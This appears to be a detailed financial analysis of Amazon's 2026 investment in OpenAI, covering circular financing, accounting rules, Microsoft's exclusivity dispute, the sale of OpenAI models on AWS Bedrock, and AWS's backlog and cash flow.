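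The $852 billion valuation and Amazon's stake of "about 5%" imply different numbers of shares. At $687.69 each, the valuation implies about 1.24 billion shares, of which Amazon has 72.7 million. For those to be exactly 5%, OpenAI would need about 1.45 billion shares, or 17% more. But "about 5%" could mean up to 5.5%, which would require only 7% more than 1.24 billion.

OpenAI may have issued more shares since the round, for example to pay employees or buy other companies. The lower percentage may also reflect employee options or other rights to future shares that the headline valuation left out. Amazon declined to comment on the size of its stake, so "between 5% and 6%" is the safest description.

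A lower percentage does not necessarily mean that Amazon lost money. At the price Amazon paid, its shares were still worth $50 billion. Multiplying 5% by the $852 billion valuation gives only $42.6 billion, but the percentage and the valuation are based on different numbers of shares.

Amazon bought preferred stock, whose holders are usually paid before common stockholders if a company is sold or closed. The stock will convert to common stock if OpenAI goes public, and Amazon expects a customary waiting period before it can sell. The shares probably carry votes, because a separate class in the letter, "Series C-NV", appears to be the nonvoting version. But Amazon has far less influence than Microsoft, which held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring.

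### The case that the money is circular

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from the supplier. IFR (2026), a financial news service, observed that most of the first $110 billion in OpenAI's funding round would come from two of its suppliers, Amazon and Nvidia. Nvidia's $30 billion creates a second circular arrangement, because OpenAI pays AWS for computing and AWS buys Nvidia's chips to provide it.

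Critics say Amazon is paying for part of its own growth. OpenAI spends more than it earns, so it needs investors' money to pay its bills. When Amazon is the investor, some of that money can return to AWS as revenue. Investors then see a fast-growing cloud business and may value Amazon more highly. OpenAI can point to the computing it has secured when it raises more money, and a higher valuation for OpenAI would increase the value of Amazon's shares in it. AWS's revenue, its backlog and OpenAI's valuation all depend partly on Amazon's money, so they are not separate signs of success.

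Amazon's $50 billion investment is about 36% of the $138 billion that OpenAI has promised to spend at AWS. Spread evenly over eight years, the commitment comes to $17.25 billion a year, so the investment could cover about 2.9 years of payments.

In a simplified example with these sums, a supplier invests $50 billion in a customer that has no other money. The supplier's operating margin is 36%, close to AWS's in 2025, and it pays its costs as they arise. All figures are running totals in billions of dollars.

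| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's revenue from the customer | 17.3 | 34.5 | 51.8 |
| Supplier's operating profit | 6.2 | 12.4 | 18.6 |
| Supplier's cash gain or loss, including the investment | −43.8 | −37.6 | −31.4 |
| Investment money the customer has left | 32.8 | 15.5 | 0 |

Late in the third year, the customer runs out of money and needs another $1.8 billion to pay that year's bill. By then the supplier has reported $18.6 billion in operating profit but has $31.4 billion less cash than when it started. If the customer fails, the supplier may have to write off its entire $50 billion stake. If the customer had raised the same money elsewhere, the supplier would have $18.6 billion more cash than when it started, and whoever provided the money would bear the loss.

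The example leaves out the up-front cost of land, buildings and chips, so a real cloud company would lose more if its customer failed. Jassy told CNBC that Amazon had already included the OpenAI partnership in its projections when it announced $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to GeekWire.

### What the charge leaves out

Circular financing differs from a sham transaction, in which two companies pass money back and forth and neither gets anything useful. OpenAI gets computing from AWS and uses it to train models and answer requests from hundreds of millions of people. It also earns income from outside Amazon, from people who pay for ChatGPT and businesses that pay to use its models in their own software, although this income does not yet cover all of its costs.

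The machines would also have had other customers. AWS could not meet all the demand for its services in 2026, and rental prices for AI chips rose during the year. If another customer would have rented the same machines at a similar price, the investment affected who got them more than how much AWS sold. This reply is strong for the short term but weaker for a contract lasting until 2034. Some of those other customers also depend on investment from their suppliers, so a fall in that investment could reduce demand from several of them at once.

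The timing also counts against the charge, because OpenAI committed $38 billion to AWS in November, almost four months before Amazon agreed to buy any shares. Amazon's investment therefore cannot be the sole reason that OpenAI became a large customer. But the companies announced OpenAI's other $100 billion commitment on the same day as the investment, and Amazon's money covers half of that sum.

The public part of the letter does not require OpenAI to spend the money at AWS, and the investment is not a rebate tied to particular bills. Amazon had paid the full amount by July 2026, but OpenAI's use of Trainium was only due to start growing in 2027, so OpenAI may spend much of the cash on other suppliers first. The investment can still help fund OpenAI's spending at AWS, though the link is harder to trace, because using Amazon's money to pay Microsoft or Oracle leaves OpenAI with more of its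 other income for AWS.

Amazon also received shares that could become far more valuable. According to Amazon, Jassy told CNBC that OpenAI was likely to be "one of the very big winners" in AI. If he is right, Amazon will profit from the stake as well as the cloud contract. Lee saw a second motive, describing the investment as a way "to trade capital for AI compute demand and cloud growth."

The shares give Amazon little protection if OpenAI cannot pay AWS, because the same failure would probably make them nearly worthless. A lender in Amazon's position would normally want security that keeps its value when the borrower fails, such as a building.

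### How the accounting rules treat it

Under US accounting rules, a supplier that pays a customer must normally treat the payment as a discount and report less revenue, unless it gets something separate in return. Shares can count as something separate, but only up to their fair value. If Amazon had paid $50 billion for shares worth $45 billion, it would have had to treat the extra $5 billion as a discount.

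The central question is therefore whether Amazon paid a fair price. Investors other than Amazon and Nvidia contributed about a third of the round's $122 billion, including $30 billion from SoftBank, which IFR did not count among OpenAI's suppliers. Their participation is evidence that the price was not just a favor from a supplier, although all the investors could have been too optimistic.

The rules also require a supplier to expect, when it signs a contract, that the customer will probably pay. Amazon's investment does not by itself become AWS revenue, because AWS still has to deliver the service.

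A company can follow all these rules and still give a flattering picture of its finances. When OpenAI pays AWS, Amazon records the payment as revenue, and the profit counts toward its operating income. A fall in the value of Amazon's OpenAI shares would appear under "other income," so readers who look only at operating results would miss it.

The usual cash figures also leave out the investment. Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of negative $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June 2026, which includes what customers paid AWS but not what Amazon spent on shares. Subtracting the $28.7 billion Amazon had paid OpenAI by then gives negative $36.3 billion.

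In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly from gains on its investments in Anthropic. This was nearly twice its operating income of $27.5 billion. Amazon values its OpenAI shares at cost until they lose value or another transaction sets a different price, so a future funding round could produce a similar gain without any cash reaching Amazon.

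Amazon told investors that its maximum loss on stakes such as the one in OpenAI is generally their recorded value plus any promised funding. That is a reasonable measure of the risk from the investment alone, but it leaves out the data centers and chips that Amazon builds for OpenAI, which could also lose value if OpenAI stopped paying.

### Lessons from the telecom boom

Suppliers have long financed their customers. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and aircraft makers sometimes help airlines pay for planes. This usually works because the customer earns enough to repay the loan, and the supplier can resell the car or plane if the customer defaults.

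The telecom boom of the late 1990s is the best-known case of vendor financing going badly wrong. Lucent, Nortel and other equipment makers lent money to new telephone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a company building a wireless network for businesses. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001. A US bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pushed Winstar to buy equipment well before Winstar needed it, which helped Lucent meet its revenue targets.

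AWS could not easily copy that method. Lucent could record a sale when it delivered equipment, even if the equipment then sat in a warehouse. AWS records most of its revenue as customers use its services, so signing OpenAI early adds to the backlog but not to that quarter's sales. The companies have not disclosed whether OpenAI must pay for machines it leaves idle, which would weaken this safeguard.

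The form of the financing is different too. Winstar had to repay its loans, and the debt made it more fragile. OpenAI does not have to repay Amazon for the shares, so the investment gives it more time to become profitable. But as a shareholder, Amazon would normally be paid after lenders if OpenAI failed.

Amazon can also afford to lose more than Lucent could. Its operations produced $161.4 billion in cash in the year to June 2026, more than three times the investment. But it also raised $67 billion in long-term debt in the first half of 2026, as it spent nearly $100 billion on property and equipment. Losing the stake would hurt Amazon, but the company could survive it. The loss would be much larger if AWS also had to find new customers for gigawatts of machines during a general fall in demand.

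The telecom boom also shows that real demand does not guarantee enough revenue. Internet traffic was growing and customers were building real networks, but they built too much capacity and could not earn enough from it soon enough. Busy AI chips in 2026 are evidence of real demand, but they do not establish that OpenAI will earn enough to pay for the chips in 2032.

### Competition regulators

More than a year before Amazon invested in OpenAI, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on similar deals. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, released in January 2025, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the investments by Amazon and Google in Anthropic. The staff documented the circular element of these deals, in which the developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

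The staff were mainly concerned about competition. They warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and skilled engineers, and harder for developers to switch clouds. Investors might also learn sensitive technical and business information that their competitors could not get. The staff did not conclude in their study that any of the partnerships broke the law.

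Some of these concerns apply to Amazon's investment more than others. Adapting models to Trainium could make it harder for OpenAI to leave AWS, and Amazon now owns shares in two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic. But the deal also reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, and having two rival cloud companies as shareholders gives OpenAI more room to bargain than it would have with a single backer.

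In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under its merger rules because it found that Microsoft had significant influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. Amazon's much smaller stake would be even harder to treat as a takeover. The letter allowed Amazon to complete the purchase only if no law or court order prohibited it, and regulators did not stop it.

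## Microsoft's objection and the sale of OpenAI models on AWS

The most serious legal threat to the February deal came from Microsoft. It had given up its claim on OpenAI's purchases of computing, so it could not object to the $138 billion that OpenAI was spending at AWS. But it still had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API. The dispute was over whether OpenAI would breach that right by selling Frontier and the stateful runtime for AI agents through AWS.

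Under the October 2025 terms, API products that OpenAI developed with other companies had to run on Azure, but non-API products did not. Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal aims to leapfrog Microsoft* (2026), published on the day of the Amazon announcement, warned that the two companies would have to "tread carefully" around these terms.

### One request through two services

Suppose an employee asks a company's AI assistant to reorder last month's printer paper if the budget allows. With a stateless API, the work goes as follows:

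1. The company's software sends the model the employee's message, some instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies that it needs to search past orders.
2. The software runs the search, then sends a second request containing everything from the first plus the result. The model has kept nothing, so it reads it all again and asks for the budget.
3. The software looks up the budget and sends a third, longer request. The model asks to place the order.
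4. The software places the order and sends a fourth request with the confirmation. The model writes a reply to the employee.

With a stateful service, the company's software sends the employee's message once. The runtime looks up the past order and the budget, places the new order and returns the reply. If the employee writes "make it double" the next day, the software sends only those words, because the runtime has kept a record of the order.

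These are different products to the customer, but inside the runtime the model may still go through the same four exchanges, because it has no memory of its own. A stateful service can therefore contain a series of stateless requests, and the companies had to decide where those requests would run.

The analyst Scott Bickley pointed out in Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026) that Microsoft would be paid for the usage if the runtime sent requests to Azure. That would respect Microsoft's rights, but AWS would depend on its main competitor for every answer. If the model ran on AWS instead, customers would get an OpenAI model's output without Azure's involvement.

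A customer who asked an agent a single question and never used its memory would be using it much like an ordinary API. Shopifreaks' *Amazon Prepared Internal Talking Points for Sales Teams to Navigate Sensitive Questions* (2026) reported that Amazon employees were allowed to say the runtime "is powered by" OpenAI's models, but not that it "enables access to" them. Holmes wrote in *What OpenAI’s ‘Stateful’ AI is Good For* that the companies' description of the service had confused buyers.

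### The joint statement of February 27

Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement on the day of the Amazon deal that it changed nothing in their own agreement and that such collaborations "were always contemplated." Azure remained the only cloud for stateless APIs that gave access to OpenAI's models, and any stateless API calls resulting from a collaboration with Amazon would also run on Azure.

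This wording could support either side. By limiting Microsoft's exclusivity to stateless APIs, the companies implied that OpenAI could offer stateful services elsewhere. But the sentence about Amazon could also cover the requests that a stateful runtime makes to its model.

It was also unclear where Frontier would run. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that OpenAI's "first party products, including Frontier," would stay on Azure. But AWS was to run Frontier for customers who bought it from AWS, a point VentureBeat had to correct in its article. The joint statement contains no exception for those customers, unless "first party" was meant to exclude what AWS sold.

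### The threat to sue

On March 18 the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon. *Microsoft considers legal action over $50b Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal* (2026), a Reuters summary published in The Financial Express, says Microsoft executives thought the plan for Frontier was unworkable and would violate the spirit of their agreement with OpenAI, "if not the letter." A person familiar with Microsoft's position said, "We will sue them if they breach it." The companies were trying to settle the matter before Frontier's launch. Reuters could not verify the report, and none of the three companies immediately commented.

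According to Techzine, Microsoft argued that all access to OpenAI's models had to go through Azure. The argument is strongest when applied to what the customer receives. A company on AWS sends a message, and an OpenAI model answers it. If adding memory exempted this service from the agreement, OpenAI could add memory to any API and make Microsoft's exclusivity nearly worthless.

OpenAI could reply that Microsoft had expressly allowed non-API products on other clouds, and that an agent with its own memory, permissions and computer was a natural example. Particle News reported that a person familiar with OpenAI's position had told the *Financial Times* that the arrangement gave no backdoor access to the stateless models. Microsoft had also welcomed the Amazon collaboration in writing less than three weeks earlier. Bickley thought OpenAI was exploiting a "loophole," but also that the joint statement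 seemed to leave stateful models outside Microsoft's exclusive rights.

Under the published wording, OpenAI had a good case for selling agents on AWS but a weaker one for running the models there. A court would have had to decide whether a request that never leaves Amazon's cloud is an "API call," and the answer probably depended on definitions in the unpublished contract. The remark about the spirit and the letter suggests that Microsoft's executives were not sure they would win.

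Microsoft also had a lot to lose by suing. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for 45%, or about $281 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. Microsoft was also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. A source cited by the *Financial Times* suggested that Microsoft had another reason for caution because regulators in the US, UK and EU were already examining its cloud licensing. OpenAI also had reason to settle because $35 billion of Amazon's investment depended on the two companies' collaboration agreement staying in force.

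### The amendment of April 27

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement on April 27, and Microsoft never sued. This section's account of the new terms comes from the summary OpenAI published that day.

| Subject | Before | From April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of OpenAI's products | Stateless APIs only on Azure | All products on any cloud |
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive, through 2032 | Nonexclusive, through 2032 |
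| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until an expert panel verified AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |

Microsoft let OpenAI sell both stateful agents and the ordinary API anywhere, so the difference between stateless and stateful no longer mattered legally. This went well beyond what the dispute required, since Microsoft could have allowed stateful agents on AWS and kept the ordinary API for itself.

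Microsoft remained OpenAI's primary cloud partner and kept its shares. OpenAI's products would "ship first on Azure," unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Read literally, the exception applies only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling, but Foley interpreted it to mean that either is enough. The companies did not announce how long Azure's head start would last, so it could be months or a few hours.

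Microsoft had paid OpenAI part of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products on its cloud, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) presented the end of those payments as something OpenAI gave up in exchange for ending exclusivity. OpenAI still had to pay Microsoft a share of its own revenue. In February, the companies had said that this included revenue from partnerships with other cloud providers. Unless the amendment changed that, Microsoft earns money when OpenAI's models sell on AWS, at least until OpenAI reaches the cap.

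Neither company published the percentage or the cap, so outsiders cannot calculate which gained more. Microsoft no longer had to worry that OpenAI would declare AGI and stop paying before 2030. In return, OpenAI got a limit on its total payments, which would be worth more the faster its revenue grew.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that exclusivity had been hurting Microsoft's own investment. Many businesses wanted to use AI models on the cloud they already had, which gave Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI. Giving up exclusivity would make Azure less attractive, but it could make Microsoft's OpenAI shares more valuable. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and turning to other developers, including Anthropic. Both could be true, since Microsoft could want its stake to gain value while relying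 less on OpenAI's models.

Foley thought the amendment mainly officially approved what was already happening. That is fair for computing, since OpenAI was already renting computers from AWS and Google. But before the amendment AWS could not sell OpenAI's proprietary models, and that changed immediately.

### OpenAI's models on Bedrock

On April 28, one day after the amendment, Amazon announced limited previews of OpenAI's latest models, its programming agent Codex, and Bedrock Managed Agents. GPT-5.4 was available immediately and GPT-5.5 would follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers*. Customers used the models through Bedrock's ordinary APIs, a kind of direct access that only Azure had previously offered. The previews did not include Frontier, the product at the center of the reported legal threat.

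OpenAI and AWS had been ready to launch the agents under the old terms. When Thompson interviewed Altman and Garman about them the previous Friday, he assumed that OpenAI was not allowed to offer its models on their own on AWS. Altman agreed that Azure provided direct access to the API while Amazon would provide a managed service, and said he felt "very good about this as a way to start." AWS was probably able to add the standalone models so quickly because its agents already needed them.

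| Date in 2026 | Release on AWS |
|---|---|
| April 28 | OpenAI models, Codex and Managed Agents, in limited preview |
| June | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Codex, in general release |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna |
| August 11 | Two cybersecurity models for eligible customers |
| September 8 | GPT-6 Astra |
| November 9 | ChatGPT Enterprise on AWS Marketplace |
| December 1 | GPT-6 Cyber and other cybersecurity models for eligible customers |

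Amazon charged the same for the GPT-5.6 models on Bedrock as OpenAI did, and Bedrock's main attraction was convenience. OpenAI said that businesses could use the security controls, billing and purchasing procedures they already had with AWS. What they spent on the models also counted toward any spending commitments they had made to AWS. A company that had promised to spend $10 million a year there could use some of that money for OpenAI's models.

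This makes the models easier to sell, but AWS's revenue may rise by less than the amount sold. If the company would otherwise have spent the same $10 million on storage and databases, its purchases of OpenAI's models do not increase AWS's revenue. Amazon benefits more when the models bring in new customers or lead existing ones to spend more than they committed.

Beyond its models, OpenAI sold a finished product, ChatGPT Enterprise, through AWS Marketplace, where customers buy other companies' software. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace* promised the same features as a direct purchase, released at the same time, and eligible spending again counted toward AWS commitments. OpenAI also launched offers on Google's and Oracle's marketplaces in 2026, according to *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’* (Haranas, 2026).

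The announcements at AWS's re:Invent conference on December 1 were mostly about cybersecurity. Eligible customers could use GPT-6 Cyber and two other GPT-6 models to find exploitable flaws in their own software and test their defenses. Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase was using OpenAI's cyber models on Bedrock to simulate attacks on its systems. OpenAI also offered customers in essential services up to $25 million in credits, enough for 500 customers at $50,000 each. Customers had until the end of March 2027 to use them. The two companies would also provide joint engineering support.

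### The promised runtime under a new name

Bedrock Managed Agents is the stateful runtime that OpenAI and Amazon promised in February. Axios reported the name change at the launch, and Altman still called the product "the SRE," short for Stateful Runtime Environment, in his interview with Thompson.

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI*, both the runtime and the model stay inside AWS. The companies therefore chose the design that Microsoft had the most reason to object to, and the amendment removed its grounds for doing so.

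The April preview came on schedule, but the service had not reached general release by December. In September, the companies were still developing the software at the center of the service. AWS's Matt Wood described an "ongoing engineering project" with OpenAI to build a "next-generation harness" for managed agents, according to Haranas.

Altman told Thompson that OpenAI was offering the managed service "exclusively with Amazon." Garman did not promise that AWS would offer such a service only for OpenAI's models. When asked whether AWS would build something similar for other developers' models, he said that it was focused on OpenAI for now and that "the fullness of time is a long time." A little over seven months later, Amazon announced a similar service for Anthropic's Claude.

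The service also gives OpenAI a way to earn back some of what it spends on computing. Altman hoped the business would be "huge" and, referring to OpenAI's purchases from AWS, said he believed there would be "a lot of revenue there to support this." Neither company has disclosed how they divide what customers pay. Garman said the service would run on a mix of GPUs and Trainium chips, with more of the work moving to Trainium over time.

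### How fast the sales grew

On December 1, OpenAI wrote that in less than six months on Bedrock its models "have grown faster than any other provider." It did not say whether it was measuring revenue, customers or tokens, and it gave no starting figure.

"Less than six months" suggests that OpenAI counted from June, when the models reached general release. That start date excludes the April preview and the two open-weight models that Bloomberg's *Amazon Will Offer OpenAI Models to Customers for First Time* (2025) reported in August 2025. OpenAI was therefore probably measuring the growth of its proprietary models from a very low base, which makes a high growth rate easy to achieve.

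For example, a new provider whose monthly sales rose from $2 million to $60 million could truthfully say that it had grown faster than an established one whose sales rose from $500 million to $900 million. The new provider's sales would have grown 30-fold, while the established provider's would have less than doubled. But the established provider would have added almost seven times as much revenue.

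OpenAI may have meant something more impressive, such as adding more revenue than any other provider over the same months. It may also have compared its first six months on Bedrock with other providers' first six months there. That comparison would favor OpenAI, because earlier providers started when far fewer businesses were buying AI, and many AWS customers had been waiting for OpenAI's models. In November, OpenAI's partnerships chief, Colleen Kapase, told Haranas that "we're seeing our business scale with AWS," but the article gives no sales figure.

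A fast start is plausible because many companies already used AWS and could easily pay for OpenAI's models through their AWS bills. But OpenAI's sales on Bedrock could grow faster than any other company's and still be much smaller than Anthropic's.

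## Delivery and Amazon's accounts to late 2026

OpenAI and AWS aimed to deploy all the Nvidia machines in their November 2025 agreement by the end of 2026. By early December 2026, OpenAI, Amazon and Nvidia had not disclosed how many of the machines were running or named any data center that housed them. There is no public figure for OpenAI's capacity at AWS at any date since it began using the first machines in November 2025, so outsiders cannot tell whether AWS will meet the target.

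### What AWS has installed

Most of the published figures cover AWS as a whole.

| Date | Statement | Whose capacity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI was already using its first machines | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's use of Trainium would begin to grow in 2027 | OpenAI, but not the Nvidia machines |
| April 2026 | AWS had deployed more than 2.1 million AI chips in a year and would add over a million Nvidia GPUs, starting in 2026 | All of AWS |
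| July 2026 | AWS was on track to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027 | All of AWS |
| October 2026 | AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds | All of AWS |

The April chip totals come from Converge Digest, and the power figure comes from Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*. D'Innocenzio reported the October rate, which Jassy gave on Amazon's earnings call.

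One chip every 14 seconds comes to about 6,200 a day. At that pace, AWS could install 300,000 chips, the assumed size of OpenAI's order, in seven weeks. But more than half of the 2.1 million chips were Trainiums. If the same was true in the fall, installing 300,000 Nvidia GPUs would take at least 14 weeks, even if every new Nvidia GPU went to OpenAI. AWS could therefore finish on time if it gave OpenAI a large share of its new Nvidia GPUs for much of the year.

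Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?*, written when the companies signed the agreement, argued that Amazon was bringing a lot of new capacity into service and letting OpenAI "jump the line." Other customers were also waiting for capacity. By October 2026, AWS had sold its capacity for that year and most of the next, according to *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026).

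Outsiders also cannot tell from Amazon's sales figures whether delivery is on schedule. With all 300,000 GPUs running, OpenAI would pay about $1.4 billion a quarter at the contract's average rate, or 3% of AWS's sales. If a third of the machines were late, AWS's sales would be about 1% lower, too small a difference to notice.

### From $244 billion to $578 billion

AWS's backlog has grown much faster than its sales. It stayed between $157 billion and $200 billion for seven quarters from the start of 2024, according to MZ (2026), who writes an investment newsletter. It then nearly tripled in a year.

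| End of | Backlog | Increase in the quarter | Average remaining life | Large contracts announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $244 billion | $44 billion | 4.1 years | OpenAI, $38 billion |
| March 2026 | $364 billion | $120 billion | 5.5 years | OpenAI, another $100 billion |
| June 2026 | $496 billion | $132 billion | 6.4 years | Anthropic, more than $100 billion |
| September 2026 | $578 billion | $82 billion | 6.1 years | Several, which Amazon listed without values |

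The September figures come from EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026). They cover only contracts with original terms of more than a year, so the backlog excludes customers who pay as they go.

Amazon does not break the backlog down by customer, but its average life helps indicate which contracts it includes. If the older contracts still averaged 4.1 years in March, the $120 billion added that quarter must have averaged about 8.3 years. That is close to the eight-year term of OpenAI's expansion, so Amazon had probably counted most or all of the $100 billion by then. The same calculation gives about 8.9 years for the next quarter's increase, which is consistent with a mix of Anthropic's ten-year contract and some shorter ones. For the third quarter it gives only 4.3 years, or nearly six after adjusting for the older contracts being three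 months closer to their end. That quarter's growth therefore seems to have come mostly from contracts of more ordinary length.

Advisor Perspectives (2026) called backlog an imperfect guide, since a service may be undelivered because the cloud company lacks capacity or because the customer does not need it yet. Some of the backlog also depends on chips that Amazon has yet to finish. MZ pointed out that both the OpenAI and the Anthropic contracts include obligations on how AWS's own chips perform. If Trainium4 came late or performed badly, Amazon might have to wait for some of this revenue even though both customers could pay.

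### Dependence on two customers

Before the February expansion, OpenAI accounted for 16% of Amazon's backlog, compared with 39% of Microsoft's and 58% of Oracle's. Aigazine took these figures from the *Financial Times*, which based them on estimates by the investment bank Jefferies. Dividing the agreement's $38 billion by Amazon's $244 billion backlog also gives about 16%.

Neither Amazon nor any analyst has published a similar figure for the fall of 2026, but the known contracts allow an estimate. OpenAI's $138 billion is 24% of $578 billion. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay at least $110 billion by April 2036, which is another 19%. Subtracting what AWS had probably delivered to the two companies by September lowers the total from 43% to about 41%. The true share could be higher because OpenAI signed another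 agreement of undisclosed size that quarter and Anthropic's figure is a minimum.

Amazon is less exposed to OpenAI and Anthropic than the large American cloud companies are as a group. Telecomlive's *Two of the biggest cash-burning AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI* summarizes a report by The Information that the two developers account for about half of those companies' combined $2 trillion backlog. On the October call, Jassy described AWS's backlog as diversified, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account with a translated transcript. That is partly fair, because without OpenAI and Anthropic the backlog would still be about $330 billion, more than the whole backlog at the end of 2025. But AWS expects the two companies to provide two-fifths of its contracted revenue, so its backlog is not diversified in the usual sense.

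A cloud company with thousands of small customers can expect a few to fail each year and can cover the loss by raising its prices slightly. If it relies on two very large customers, it may lose nothing for years and then a great deal at once. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on the same investors' confidence in AI, so they could run short of money at the same time, when other cloud companies would be looking for new customers too.

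A large customer also has bargaining power long before it fails. If OpenAI asked to pay less or to take its machines later, AWS might agree, because reclaiming that much equipment and renting it out again could cost more than the concession. Amazon's backlog would then shrink or turn into revenue more slowly, without a breach of contract.

However, OpenAI's share of the backlog exaggerates how much of AWS's income is at stake in any one year. On the most likely schedule, OpenAI will pay about $19 billion a year once both parts of its commitment are running. That is about 10% of AWS's current annual sales rate of $184 billion. If AWS grows as fast as Jassy expects, the same amount would be about 5% of its sales by late 2028.

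### Rising profits and negative cash flow

AWS's sales rose 39.3% from a year earlier to $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, their fastest growth in nearly five years. Amazon reported that AWS's operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion, a margin of about 39%. Over the same twelve months Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion.

Free cash flow fell by $57.2 billion because spending on property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales and incentives, rose by $94.8 billion, while cash from operations rose by only $37.6 billion, to $168.3 billion.

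Fast growth makes this worse even when every machine earns a good return. In a hypothetical cloud company, each $10 billion of machines starts earning money the year after purchase. The machines bring in $3.5 billion a year after running costs for five years, or $17.5 billion in all, so they pay for themselves in less than three years of use. The company doubles its purchases twice, then holds them steady. The figures are in billions of dollars.

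| Year | Spent on new machines | Cash from machines in use | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −10.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 | −16.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 10.5 | −29.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 24.5 | −15.5 |
| 5 | 40 | 38.5 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 40 | 52.5 | +12.5 |

Free cash flow is lowest in the third year, when cash from the machines has just tripled. It recovers only after the company stops increasing its purchases. By the end of the fifth year the company has spent $73 billion more than it has taken in, and it must fund the difference from other sources. If rents fell in the fourth year, it would earn less on everything it had already bought.

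Amazon's purchases are still rising. It spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter alone, according to 鲍, and expects to spend about $220 billion in all of 2026. To keep to that total, it would have to spend less than $50 billion in the fourth quarter. The drop would be short, since *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy expects to spend "meaningfully more in 2027."

In July, Amazon raised its planned 2026 spending above $200 billion, and Jassy gave the higher price of memory chips as the main reason, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). Some of the increase therefore does not buy extra capacity.

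### How much of this comes from OpenAI

OpenAI's effect on Amazon's accounts is clearest in the backlog. The $100 billion expansion accounts for about 30% of the increase from $244 billion to $578 billion, and the original $38 billion agreement probably accounts for most of the increase in the quarter before that.

It had much less effect on sales. AWS sold $13 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If every GPU in the November agreement had been running throughout the quarter, OpenAI would have contributed about $1.4 billion of that, or four percentage points of the 39.3% growth. Even if the contract charged half as much again in its early years, the contribution would be about six points. AWS's growth rate has risen by 19 points since the third quarter of 2025, so most of the acceleration must have come from other customers. (These estimates leave out AWS's sales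 of OpenAI's models on Bedrock. Jassy said in October that their use was growing fast, but gave no revenue.)

Anthropic probably did more for AWS's profits than OpenAI did. AWS's operating margin rose by about two percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, while other cloud companies' margins were flat or falling. *Amazon's Bedrock Mix and Anthropic Deal Terms* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) traced the gain mainly to customers spending more on Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, where OpenAI's proprietary models were not yet on sale.

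Amazon does not disclose how much it spends on machines for OpenAI. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt for construction, the 0.54 gigawatts needed for 300,000 GPUs would cost about $24 billion. That is 11% of the roughly $211 billion Amazon spent on property and equipment in the twelve months to September, though Amazon may have spent some of the $24 billion before or after that period. Free cash flow would therefore have been negative even without those machines. Amazon has probably also started paying for OpenAI's Trainium capacity, since it buys land and equipment up to two years before it bills customers for them. No estimate of that cost is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon would have had positive free cash flow without OpenAI as a customer.

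Amazon's purchases of OpenAI's shares did not add to the outflow, because free cash flow excludes them.

### The argument over the spending

Jassy's main defense is that AWS has already sold the capacity it is building. Millward reported that Amazon has planned its capital expenditure for the next eight to ten quarters and can see large capacity deals into 2029. Jassy had also told investors in July that servers earn back their cost in under three years, on contracts of five years or more, according to VectorShift's summary of the call.

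Jassy also argued that Amazon makes more from each dollar than its rivals do, because it owns most of its data centers or leases them for long periods and designs some of its own chips. Some cloud companies rent capacity from "neoclouds," smaller firms that specialize in AI chips. He estimated that their operating margin on that capacity was about 35 percentage points lower than it would be on data centers with long leases. He said AWS's AI margins were improving rapidly and were well above those of its older business at a similar stage.

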